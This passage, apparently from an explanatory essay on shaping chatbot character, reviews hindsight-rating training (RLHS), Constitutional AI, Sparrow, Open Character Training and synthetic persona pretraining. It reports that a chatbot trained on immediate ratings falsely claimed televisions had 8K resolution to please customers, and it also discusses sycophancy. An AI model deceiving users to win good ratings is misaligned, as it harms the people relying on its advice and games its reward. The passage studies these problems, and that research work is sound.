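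*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a simulated shop. The customer needed one particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, but only the chatbot could see the features of the three products. One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the simulated customer had found out more about the purchase. In one example, the first version falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the second correctly said that none did.

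In a trial, 200 people each shopped with one of the two versions and rated it before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. *True utility* is −1 for a product that lacks the required feature, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest available price.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
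| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

On average, customers of the version trained on immediate ratings would have been better off buying nothing. Yet people were equally satisfied with both versions at the end of the conversation, so an A/B test that measured only immediate satisfaction could not have detected the difference.

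Another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, gave all the training ratings, so the human trial tested the trained chatbots but not whether real raters would judge well in hindsight. The trial used only ten shopping scenarios, with replies written in advance. Hindsight training also improved results on general tests of false claims, but it had little effect on sycophancy. On one sycophancy test, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 68.5%, the version trained on immediate ratings 70.0% and the hindsight version 66.7%.

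The method depends on the quality of the simulation. Liang and colleagues argue that errors in the simulated outcome give the agent no incentive to deceive, provided that the simulator never sees what the agent said. The errors can still affect the advice: if the simulator wrongly predicts that cold-soup cafés thrive in small towns, the agent will learn to recommend them, though without intending to deceive. It is easy to simulate whether a television has 8K resolution, but hard to simulate the effect of a conversation about a dead dog, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long chains of cause and effect would need a more elaborate simulation. A developer could instead ask real users about the outcome some weeks later, but that is slow, and the people who reply may not be typical.

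### Writing the character down

Few users would praise an agent for some kinds of good conduct, such as admitting that it has never owned a cat, so developers have tried to write down what they want. In 2022 DeepMind trained a dialogue agent called Sparrow partly on people's judgements of whether it had broken particular rules. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from the same year, used a language model for much of this work. The model criticised and revised replies according to written principles, and its choices between replies were then used to train the reward model. This made feedback much cheaper, but it made the agent's conduct depend on how the language model applied the principles.

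Rubrics apply the same idea to a single kind of message. The earlier experiments showed that a quality can decline when a rubric gives it too little weight, as initiative did under AnthroDial's rubric, and that a rubric can also encourage unrequested agreement.

*Character training* aims to shape the agent's whole manner and apparent values. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic builds on Constitutional AI to shape the character of its Claude models, and that OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec, a document that lists the behaviour the company wants. Neither company has disclosed its full method, so outsiders can read the documents and test the finished models, but they cannot tell how much of the models' conduct comes from the documents rather than from other rewards. They must also largely take OpenAI's word that it has removed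 the goblin reward and will block releases over faults in personality.

Maiya and colleagues built a version that anyone can inspect. For each of 11 characters, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, was given the statements and answered messages in character. They then used direct preference optimisation to train a smaller model to prefer these answers to its own usual ones. The smaller model then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and held 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on these too. They did this with three smaller models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

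The trained characters lasted better than prompted ones. When a conversation began with a reply from the original model and the user then asked for more, a classifier still recognised the trained character. It scored 0.95 for Llama, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 when training left out the self-written texts. GLM 4.5 Air, the model used as a judge, rated the trained Llama's replies more coherent than a prompted Llama's in 89% of comparisons, but for Gemma the figure was only 57%. GLM 4.5 Air had also written the example answers for training, and Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that relying on models in this way may be circular. They did not ask people to rate the characters.

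They also conclude that character training does not reduce ability, except for a character designed to mislead. Their Qwen results on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, fit this poorly. The "flourishing" character, which is meant to be candid and tell hard truths, lowered Qwen's score from 54.7% to 47.9%, and a "loving" character lowered it to 47.4%. Both drops are more than four times the statistical uncertainty. The other two models' scores changed much less, so the damage is not inevitable, but training a model on a document that praises honesty does not guarantee an honest model.

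*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) introduces the character earlier, while the model is first learning from text. Its constitution has 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, relationships and wellbeing. The replies used in later training cite the articles they follow, so a reader can check whether a reply fits its cited article, although the citation does not prove that the article shaped the reply.

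### Specifying character or learning it from users

Advocates of describing an agent's character in writing argue that no set of ratings can cover every situation, and that an agent with settled traits will cope better with new ones. Maiya and colleagues want to develop broad values, such as curiosity and open-mindedness, that would help the agent engage with many kinds of people, rather than personalise it to each user's preferences. A written description can also include conduct that users would rate poorly at the time, such as an unwelcome correction. People outside the company can read the description and object to it.

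People who favor learning a chatbot's character from its users reply that whoever writes a document describing that character is guessing what users want. In real conversations, millions of people show what they find funny, comforting or tiresome, and they do not all want the same thing. Someone playing out a detective story needs a chatbot with a different manner than someone filling in a tax form does, and a document written by a few employees may impose the employees' taste on both. Live tests can also reveal mistakes that a company's reward model has missed, as they did with version 12 of Meta's character chatbot.

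The two sides disagree mainly about whether a person's reaction is good evidence of what is good for that person. It usually is for jokes or the length of a greeting, which are mainly meant to please, but the evidence suggests it is not for advice. In Liang and colleagues' shop, people were equally satisfied with a chatbot that misled them and one that did not. It therefore makes sense to set written rules for honesty and limits on flattery, and to let users' reactions shape the agent's manner within them.

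A written character still needs testing, because small differences in wording matter. The "flourishing" and "loving" documents both describe a kind, well-meaning agent. Maiya and colleagues repeatedly made each trained model choose which of two traits to display. They found that the "flourishing" version leaned more towards ethics and less towards sycophancy, while the "loving" version was gentler and more contemplative. A company could test two drafts on users as it would two versions of a model, provided it also asked those users later how the advice had turned out.
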